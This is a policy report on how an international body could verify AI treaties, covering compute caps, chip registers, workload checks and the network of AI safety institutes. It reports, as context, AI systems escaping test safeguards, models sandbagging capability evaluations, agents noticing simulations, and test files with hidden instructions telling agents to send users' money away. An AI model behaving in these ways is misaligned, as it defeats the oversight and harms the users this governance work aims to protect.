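# Candidate predecessors for an international AI verification body

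## What would an AI verification body do, and why consider a predecessor?

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states are keeping an agreement to limit or supervise advanced artificial intelligence. None exists, because there is no such treaty to verify. The closest models come from arms control, where for more than sixty years governments have signed treaties that let inspectors visit factories, count missiles, seal containers or read instruments on another state's territory. In that tradition, verification must be good enough for the other parties to rely on the result, which means it must be accurate and must also detect a violation before the violator has got what it wanted.

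Governments that signed an AI treaty would want its verification body to start work soon afterwards, but training inspectors and developing and testing methods take time. An existing organisation could begin this work before the treaty. If a later verification body takes over methods, staff or working relations that the organisation developed, the organisation is its predecessor, and the work it did before the treaty is incubation. Whether incubation is worthwhile depends first on what the verification body would have to do.

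### Two states and a cap on training runs

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips to set its internal parameters, and the number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model can become. The processing power is called compute. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 290 days, and ten such centres working together on one model would reach it in about 29. Neither government can tell from its own capital what the other country's data centres are doing, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions.

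The body would start by collecting declarations in which each state lists its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and the training runs carried out there. A declaration is useful even from a government that others distrust, because it commits that government to specific figures that they can check.

Inspectors then check the states' declarations. At a declared site, they might count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, read meters and examine logs of what the chips computed. The last task, known as workload verification, is establishing what a set of chips did, such as training a model or serving it to users, and is probably the hardest technically. Inspectors also have to look for data centres that a state left off its list, which requires evidence from elsewhere, such as electricity consumption, chip exports and satellite images. Some visits are routine,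 while others are challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another.

Analysts then compare the declarations with what the inspectors and instruments found. Some mismatch is normal because chips fail, sit idle or move between buildings. The analysts ask the state to explain the gaps, and they judge whether what remains unexplained could hide a violation. In the example, 5,000 missing chips would take at least fifteen years to break the cap, but half a million could break it in two months, and an inspectorate that visited once a year would learn of it far too late.

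Finally, the body reports to the parties on what it examined, which discrepancies it found and whether the state resolved them. Enforcement is up to governments. If the report points to a violation, they decide whether to impose sanctions, suspend the treaty or resume their own large training runs. Enforcement can therefore fail even when the verification body does its job very well.

Verification also differs from evaluating a model's safety, which government institutes do when they test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or evade its operators' control. Under the cap, an inspector only needs to know how many operations were used to train a model, because that number determines whether it complies, however dangerous the model is. If governments instead banned models with certain capabilities, inspectors would have to evaluate the models to verify compliance. The choice of limit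 therefore affects which existing organisation looks like a suitable predecessor.

### Who sends the inspectors

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sort past practice into three inspector models. The most common is party-on-party inspection, in which officials of one state inspect another. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to check every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the second model, the agreement creates a new organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has about 100 international civil servants on inspection work. The third model is delegated inspection,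 in which a treaty assigns the job to an existing organisation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 assigned the checking of civilian nuclear programmes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was then eleven years old and now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, whose database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states used party-on-party inspectors (each state inspecting the other) 95 per cent of the time and institutional inspectors, meaning those of an international organisation, 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share was 47.4 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the gap to coordination and credibility. Two states can manage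 mutual inspection, but twenty states all inspecting one another would have to manage 380 inspecting relationships. A suspected state also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

Judging by the record, the two governments in the two-state cap would most likely inspect each other without an international body. A body becomes more attractive as more states join, but slightly more than half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties still had no institutional inspectors.

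Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties inspecting each other. The database also holds ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own satellites and sensors and seven that forbid concealment from them, all in bilateral treaties. From these patterns, the three authors sketch an AI regime that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with on-site inspection as the backstop. They would also have anomalies in the compute data automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspected violator had a great power as a patron.

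These numbers came out of a research sprint in April 2026, in which about sixty arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the Centre's datasets for two days. The shares must count mechanisms rather than treaties, because no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9 per cent. A treaty with many mechanisms therefore counts for more than a treaty with one. The shares measure how often states chose a model, not how well it worked or whether inspectors caught anyone cheating.

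The 47.4 per cent figure also combines organisations that a treaty created with existing ones that a treaty used, which limits its value for choosing a predecessor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nonetheless recommend a purpose-built inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, and advise against giving the IAEA additional AI duties. They may be right, but their counts are equally consistent with delegating the work to an existing organisation. A purpose-built inspectorate could also have a predecessor, an existing organisation that develops the methods and trains the first inspectors, then hands both over to the new body.

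### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The idea of an international institution with a role in verification gained government backers on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable at any given time. The signatories said they were prompted by recent cases in which AI systems got round test safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. The Jakarta Post, in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), linked this to the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

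The signatories' first demand is that companies accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and the second is that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. In the third, they ask UN member states "to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". They want the institution to be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Verifying whether a system has crossed such a threshold would involve evaluating its capabilities.

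Twenty-two people signed at the launch: leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). An agreement among the signatories alone would leave out the United States and China, whose companies train most of the largest models. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Donald Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", while China does not object to international oversight within the UN.

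The Call is not binding. It creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no testing regime, and governments would still have to negotiate all of these (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It has gathered some support since. Stanciuc counted 21 supporting countries a day after the launch. By 30 October, more than thirty political leaders had backed an appeal for an international AI agency, very probably this one, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that PYMNTS summarised in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call on its first day and repeated its third demand almost word for word (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister went further in the General Assembly the following weekend, raising the idea of a UN framework convention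 on AI safeguards.

Most later initiatives have had narrower aims. On 13 October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of security incidents for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. On 9 November, France issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and Stubb confirmed Finland's support. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), described commitments to independent assessments and better incident reporting, but noted that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026)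 reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Three days later Britain, which had not signed the Call at its launch, agreed with Norway to explore closer work on testing and evaluation between its AI Security Institute and AI Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers also agreed to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce international cooperation. This is a bilateral statement of intent, but incubation might grow from the kind of practical cooperation it describes.

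The third demand leaves the main institutional choice open. A government could sign it and then press for an existing organisation to take on verification, for a new one, or for existing bodies to do preparatory work while diplomats negotiate. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests what powers he has in mind, but not who should hold them.

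### Incubate now, or build when needed

The first argument for incubating a verification body now is that it needs time to recruit inspectors, test instruments in working data centres and agree how companies can open their records without revealing their secrets. Much of this work does not depend on a treaty's final text. Governments may well agree on limits only after a shock, and then want inspections within months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate that needed two years to start work could miss a whole generation of systems. An existing organisation already has a budget, a legal status and officials who know their counterparts.

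Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about AI governance in general in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They think that only networks of separate bodies can keep up with the technology, and that governments should expand the existing ones instead of consolidating them. This advice may not suit inspection, because somebody has to be answerable for a single finding.

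Those who would rather build a verification body when it is needed think that political will determines how quickly it can be set up. Once governments want an inspectorate, they can fund it generously, lend it staff from their own agencies and set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that readies a treaty organisation before the treaty takes effect. Until then, it is hard to know exactly what to prepare, because counting chips under a compute cap requires different staff from testing models under a capability ban. A predecessor also brings its own members and mandate (the tasks and powers that governments have legally given it), and a state that would admit inspectors from a new organisation might refuse them from one that developed among its rivals.

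Early work could also become outdated. The inspection protocols introduced with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 still largely hold, but protocols for AI would need continuous revision. That makes a manual written in 2026 less valuable and a standing staff who know how to rewrite it more valuable, so both camps can use this point.

Verification is meant to let one government find out what is happening in another's data centres. Enforcing existing laws does not do that, though it may be a good way to reduce harm in the near term. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, prefers enforcement. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, whereas Europe and the United States could enforce their laws on AI and computer intrusion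 now.

The disagreement between the first two positions is largely about how much useful preparation can be done without a treaty text, and how long earlier inspection bodies took to start work once governments wanted them. It also depends on which of four serious candidate organisations would incubate the new body.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, brings together government bodies that work on testing advanced models. The IAEA runs Safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections for nuclear material. Safeguards is the closest existing system to what an AI treaty would need. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has long negotiated common policy standards and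 collected comparable information from governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) assesses evidence for UN member states, and released its first thematic brief on the day Støre and Stubb launched their Call.

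## What must be ready before inspections can begin?

The verification body would need four things on its first day, whichever organisation did the preparatory work. The first two are tested procedures and instruments for checking what states declare, and people able to use them. The third is a set of access arrangements that protect secrets by settling what inspectors may see and take away. The fourth is legal authority, without which a company could refuse to let inspectors in. A predecessor is useful to the extent that it can supply some of these before a treaty exists.

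### Where the lead times come from

Many verification methods have been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, each containing up to a hundred measures. It is a catalogue, so most of the judgments about what is ready come from three other works.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long it would take to design and implement roughly a hundred methods. They rated a method's feasibility as high if they knew of no major technological hurdle, and as medium if it needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They assumed governments everywhere would act with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the numbers.

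In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres at little cost, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that a treaty might have to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. On those assumptions, they judged that inspectors could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their more optimistic headline finding, that states could verify many AI agreements now, refers mainly to deals to share knowledge, chips or other resources, and does not extend to a cap on training runs.

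*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper gives few dates, but Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people need relatively little preparation. States could probably get round the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal.

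The three works are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports, and Scher and Thiergart drew on Baker's research before he published it.

The lead times also run from the day someone starts serious work, and on most methods nobody had. In early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, most of the research problems on their list were receiving little or no attention. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the leading hardware proposal, and of another $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally. So when Scher and Thiergart wrote "2–4 years" in November 2024, they were not predicting a working method by 2028. MIRI's *Summary*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in March 2026, restates their findings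 without new lead times. (MIRI, where the two wrote their report, holds that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that a halt is verifiable.)

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Under the two-state cap, inspectors would first want to know how many AI chips each state has and where they are. Owners would record each chip's serial number and location in a register and update it after every sale. Inspectors would then visit a site, pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips.

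Random sampling works well for detecting missing chips. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 5,000 are missing, inspectors who check 60 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 500 are missing, they need to check about 600 for the same chance. The method depends on reliable labels, and it fails if the owner can bring in chips from another site just before the visit.

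Inspectors therefore also have to watch the site between visits. They can install cameras aimed at the chips, seal equipment, and monitor everything that passes through the gates, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. They can also check the building against its plans, as the IAEA does, if possible during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. These measures can reveal that someone has removed, added or swapped chips, but very little about what the chips are computing.

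Most of this could start soon. Scher and Thiergart rated the register and the chip count highly feasible and estimated that each would take less than a year, and that gate monitoring would take less than two. MIRI still thought in 2026 that states could begin in-person inspections almost immediately if they agreed to admit the inspectors. The workload could be large, though. If developers can train one model across many small sites, inspectors may have to cover data centres with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

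Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling a register. They could follow each batch of new chips from the factory to its data centre, since fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to trace, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, but it is hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. A new body would probably depend on national intelligence agencies for leads, as the IAEA often has.

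A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. The weakness is that a state could extract the key and have a different machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years. Nearly two years later, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classed it as feasible with existing technology but not yet used to check export controls.

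### Workload verification

The methods for finding out what the chips did are much less ready than the methods for counting them.

The basic approach is compute accounting. A data centre's operator logs every job, and inspectors verify as many as they can, then work out whether the unverified remainder is big enough to hide a violation. A site with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example performs about 10^26 useful operations a month, a tenth of the cap. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 5 per cent would take about sixteen years to reach the cap. But across a hundred such sites, the unexplained 5 per cent would equal the output of half a million chips. If a developer could link the sites together, it could exceed the cap in two months.

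Even an accurate log can be hard to verify. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that theoretically needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector cannot easily tell whether the extra operations were repetition or a second job that the operator left out of the log.

Inspectors can test a log entry by rerunning part of the job. Developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a copy at random, resume training from it with the declared code and data on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and it also confirms what data the developer used. However, the developer may be able to forge copies that pass, and a computer that both sides trust does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart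 rated the method's feasibility as medium and gave a timeline of one to five years.

Sensors offer a less intrusive check, because training a model and serving it to users tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. By itself, this check is easy to cheat. A state might disguise training as serving by running perhaps 20 per cent slower, which a government could tolerate. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors first watch approved jobs run, with access to the code, and record the power pattern. Inspectors would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart thought this was possible within two years.

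Researchers have started to work on these problems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, including episodes of training hidden inside declared serving. That is the right test to run, but inspectors would need the method to work across 100,000 chips whose owner is trying to fool them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to let an operator use the data going into and out of a cluster of chips to prove that it ran no undeclared jobs, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. The method does not check whether the declared jobs complied with the rules.

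Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. They would have the operator divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text, which needs little capacity, while chips training one model must constantly exchange large updates. Scher and Thiergart thought states could do this in less than a year with existing network equipment, cameras and inspections, without showing anyone their code. This is one of their most useful suggestions for a treaty that arrives early, but it would interfere with image and video services, and better techniques for training over slow connections could defeat it.

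The most ambitious option is to attach a secure monitoring computer to each chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to five years for this. Baker and colleagues point out that close monitoring could require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Security features built into the chips would avoid the need for extra devices, but if existing features prove too weak, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

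### Checking model evaluations

If a treaty bans certain capabilities, inspectors also have to check model evaluations. They need to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The test has to measure what it is meant to measure, and inspectors have to run it without learning the developer's secrets or revealing their own questions.

For the identity check, a computer can reduce a model's code and parameters to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors compare the hash from the test with the hash from the system that serves users. To protect both sides' secrets, the computation takes place in a sealed part of the chip that runs only software both have approved. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years. They thought that researchers had largely solved the problem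 in principle, but doubted that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation. The partners took part willingly, which makes the pilot a much easier setting than a treaty between rivals.

Capability tests have weaknesses that better chips will not fix. A developer can train a model to underperform, a model may underperform without being told to, and evaluators may miss a technique that would have revealed a dangerous ability. In March 2026, MIRI thought capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An inspectorate for a capability ban would therefore start with much weaker methods than one for a compute cap, even if governments had settled every question of access.

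### Interviewing staff

Inspectors can also question the people who would have to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. An inspector would interview engineers and technicians privately, keep to an agreed list of questions to avoid collecting trade secrets, and compare the answers. A whistleblower programme would also give staff a safe way to report violations, perhaps with rewards or a guarantee of asylum.

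Interviews can reveal any kind of violation, including an undeclared data centre that no instrument has found. They need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that both interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in under a year. How well they would work is unclear. A government could limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group, and as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know.

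### Trading secrecy for readiness

Scher and Thiergart thought that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, whereas Harack and colleagues thought that inspectors could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing. The difference probably has more to do with access than with technology. An inspector who can read the code running on a chip can tell whether it is training a model or serving one to users without any new sensor, and one who can walk through the building can count chips that have no way of reporting their location. Physical access, which could extend to inspecting a whole laboratory from the inside, can therefore substitute for instruments that do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues allowed for little such access because they wanted methods that would work even where a state uses AI for its most secret work.

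How much a state reveals depends on the inspection method. A chip count reveals the size and location of its data centres, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Code and parameters are far more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and Thiergart think that governments may come to guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Inspectors could therefore count chips by hand instead of tracking them remotely without exposing much sensitive information, but reading code instead of using workload sensors would expose a great deal.

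Access arrangements can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. Hosts can escort inspectors everywhere, as they do in nuclear arms control. Inspectors who read code could live at the site and have only limited contact with their home country. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose a base.

Baker and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement in which both sides secure a small computing cluster. The inspecting side supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The host controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets only a short answer out, such as "pass" or "fail", so that the developer's files stay inside once loaded. If it worked, inspectors could use the same cluster to re-run training jobs and evaluate models.

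A predecessor could build a prototype with a company that volunteered, then invite outside experts to try to break into it. Baker and colleagues recommend roughly this order for all the technical layers: pilots, then attacks by the best available experts, and only then mass production. But two rivals will trust a device only after engineers from both have taken samples apart and watched its manufacture. A predecessor with members from only one side could finish the engineering and still leave this mutual vetting until after the treaty.

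### Finding and keeping the people

Existing inspectorates already do careful technical work like checking serial numbers and reading seals. Baker and colleagues think research on workload verification most needs experience in computer security, supported by knowledge of machine learning and chip hardware. Companies compete hard for people with those skills.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000–130,000 a year, and say that senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier models may earn $500,000–3 million. On these figures, the lowest-paid of the engineers earn nearly four times as much as the highest-paid inspectors. The paper cites no source for either range and does not say whether the engineers' pay includes company shares, which can be a large part of it. The gap is clearly wide, but these figures cannot establish its size. The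 comparison is also between ordinary inspectors and some of the best-paid people in the industry, and few inspection jobs would require someone who could lead the training of a frontier model.

Pay matters more for an AI inspectorate than for older ones. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer private employers, while a good AI inspector could leave for a company at any time. The OPCW has the added problem of a seven-year limit on staff service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. A predecessor could start recruiting before a treaty and learn which salaries and career paths keep people. It could also borrow engineers from companies, but they might later have to inspect a former employer or its competitors.

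### Legal authority

Inspectors need a right to enter buildings, most of which belong to companies. The treaty would have to oblige states to accept inspections, and each state would then need laws requiring its companies to submit declarations, keep logs and admit inspectors. Employees who answer inspectors' questions about confidential work would need protection.

The treaty should also settle what happens when a state refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could define refusal as a procedural violation and presume that an uncooperative state is hiding something more serious, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a state could block every inspection and still claim that no violation had been proved.

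Some legal authority already exists, since American export law can attach conditions to chips sold abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export controls to test methods that a wider agreement could adopt later. This would provide practical experience with tracking chips, but American export law gives no other country the right to inspect a data centre in Virginia.

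States could also cooperate without a formal treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues to follow the model of the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Peer review would give officials practice in reading each other's declarations, but it would not let inspectors enter a building if the owner objected.

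| Need | What a predecessor could prepare without a treaty | What has to wait for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Design chip registers and sampling plans; test sensors, job re-runs and evaluation checks in volunteers' data centres; invite experts to defeat them | Final choice of methods to fit the agreed limit; vetting of devices by every party; installation at all declared sites |
| People | Recruit and train a core staff; write inspection and interview procedures; test pay and career terms | The full inspectorate, matched to the number of sites; agreement on which inspectors each state will admit |
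| Access arrangements that protect secrets | Draft rules for escorts, code access and data leaving a site; build and attack a prototype shared cluster | Consent to use them at particular sites, especially sites that do military or intelligence work |
| Legal authority | Draft model treaty clauses and national laws; gain experience under export controls or voluntary agreements | The duty to declare, the right of entry, protection for staff who talk, and the consequences of refusal |

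## Could the network of AI safety institutes become the core of an inspectorate?

Of the four candidates, only the Network consists mainly of organisations that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 to give governments their own specialists to examine what the leading companies were building. Other governments followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to link their institutes. On 21 November 2024, ten members launched the Network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

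If a treaty banned models with certain capabilities, governments would probably turn to these institutes first, but the institutes would have much less to offer if the treaty capped training runs. Their joint work has been testing models they already have access to, and an inspectorate would also have to find models that a state hides.

### What the Network is

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called it a "forum" in the mission statement they issued at its launch, and chose four areas of work: research on risks and capabilities, testing, shared guidance, and help for countries outside the group. None of these involves inspection, and each institute acts only within the mandate its own government has given it.

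*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the launch, described the Network as a gathering of separate entities rather than an entity itself. It had no secretariat, no dedicated funding and no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions. British and American officials did most of the organising. Such a gathering cannot hire inspectors, own cameras or sign agreements with states, so its members would have to do this on its behalf.

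At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name and made the United Kingdom coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government announced no secretariat, budget or new powers with these changes.

The institutes themselves have staff and money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the more established institutes each employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts, and that annual budgets were typically around $10 million. Britain's was far larger, at about £50 million. Most of the institutes were months old at the time, so the figures are a poor guide to their size today. CSIS also compared what the members planned to do and found that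 only the European Union's AI Office would investigate breaches of the law.

### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint tests. For the first, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4 per cent, although both used the same worked examples to prompt the model. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to how each program extracted the answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

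The teams also ran a reading-comprehension test, for which they deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team let the model reason step by step, spent longer improving its prompts and measured a score of 82.7. Singapore's team measured 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. If a treaty had banned any model that scored above 80, the American team would have reported a violation and the other two would have cleared the same model. Inspectors from rival states could disagree like this in good faith, and each side would suspect the other of choosing prompts to get the result it wanted. The teams discussed registering their methods before a test, which would remove some of that suspicion.

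The second test was about languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the members tested two other downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, ranging from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

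Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. An inspectorate would need to test models in several languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in one may answer it in another. It would also need native speakers to judge the answers, and a network can find them more easily than a single institute.

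The third and largest test covered agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network published early results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and completed the harmless ones safely. On average, one of the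 two agents passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the other passed 23 per cent.

Seah and colleagues were more interested in the methods than in the scores, and what went wrong is more useful to a future inspectorate than the pass rates:

- Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour alongside human experts. Depending on the grader and the language, they disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, and were usually more lenient.
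- In the cybersecurity part, which Britain led, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those attempts might have succeeded on working machines.
- The Canadian team found that agents were sometimes harder to attack in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were simply worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.
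- In at least seven English cases, an agent appeared to notice that it was in a simulation. One agreed to generate a false identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

Lenient graders, faulty computers and poor language skills all make a model look safer or less capable than it is. A cheating state would want inspectors to make these errors. The institutes discovered them on friendly terms, with little harm done and no treaty at stake, which is a good argument for incubating an inspectorate within the network.

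However, the sample was small. A pass rate near 50 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the results for fraud and leaks came from a single run. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues list it among the participants, so it apparently gained no direct experience from the two larger tests.

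### Common guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which the UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, check the transcripts for errors and report how uncertain the results are. These points are elementary, but a treaty body would need its parties to accept the same rules.

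The members left five questions open, including two that inspectors would face from the start under a capability ban. One was how much to disclose about a test, since a full description could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The other was how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and software, rather than the model alone.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator uses tests someone else has designed. The most useful part for an inspectorate is probably the advice on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings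 until a model performs as well as it can. Inspectors would need to know what a model can do when someone tries hard, and its ordinary behaviour may not reveal that.

The members' guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests, interpret results, test agents, try to break a model's safeguards, or study how much a model helps people with a task. Inspectors enforcing a capability ban would depend on most of this work. They would need new tests, for example, because developers can train a model on public tests. The members have said that later guidance may cover some of the gaps, and agents are next, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

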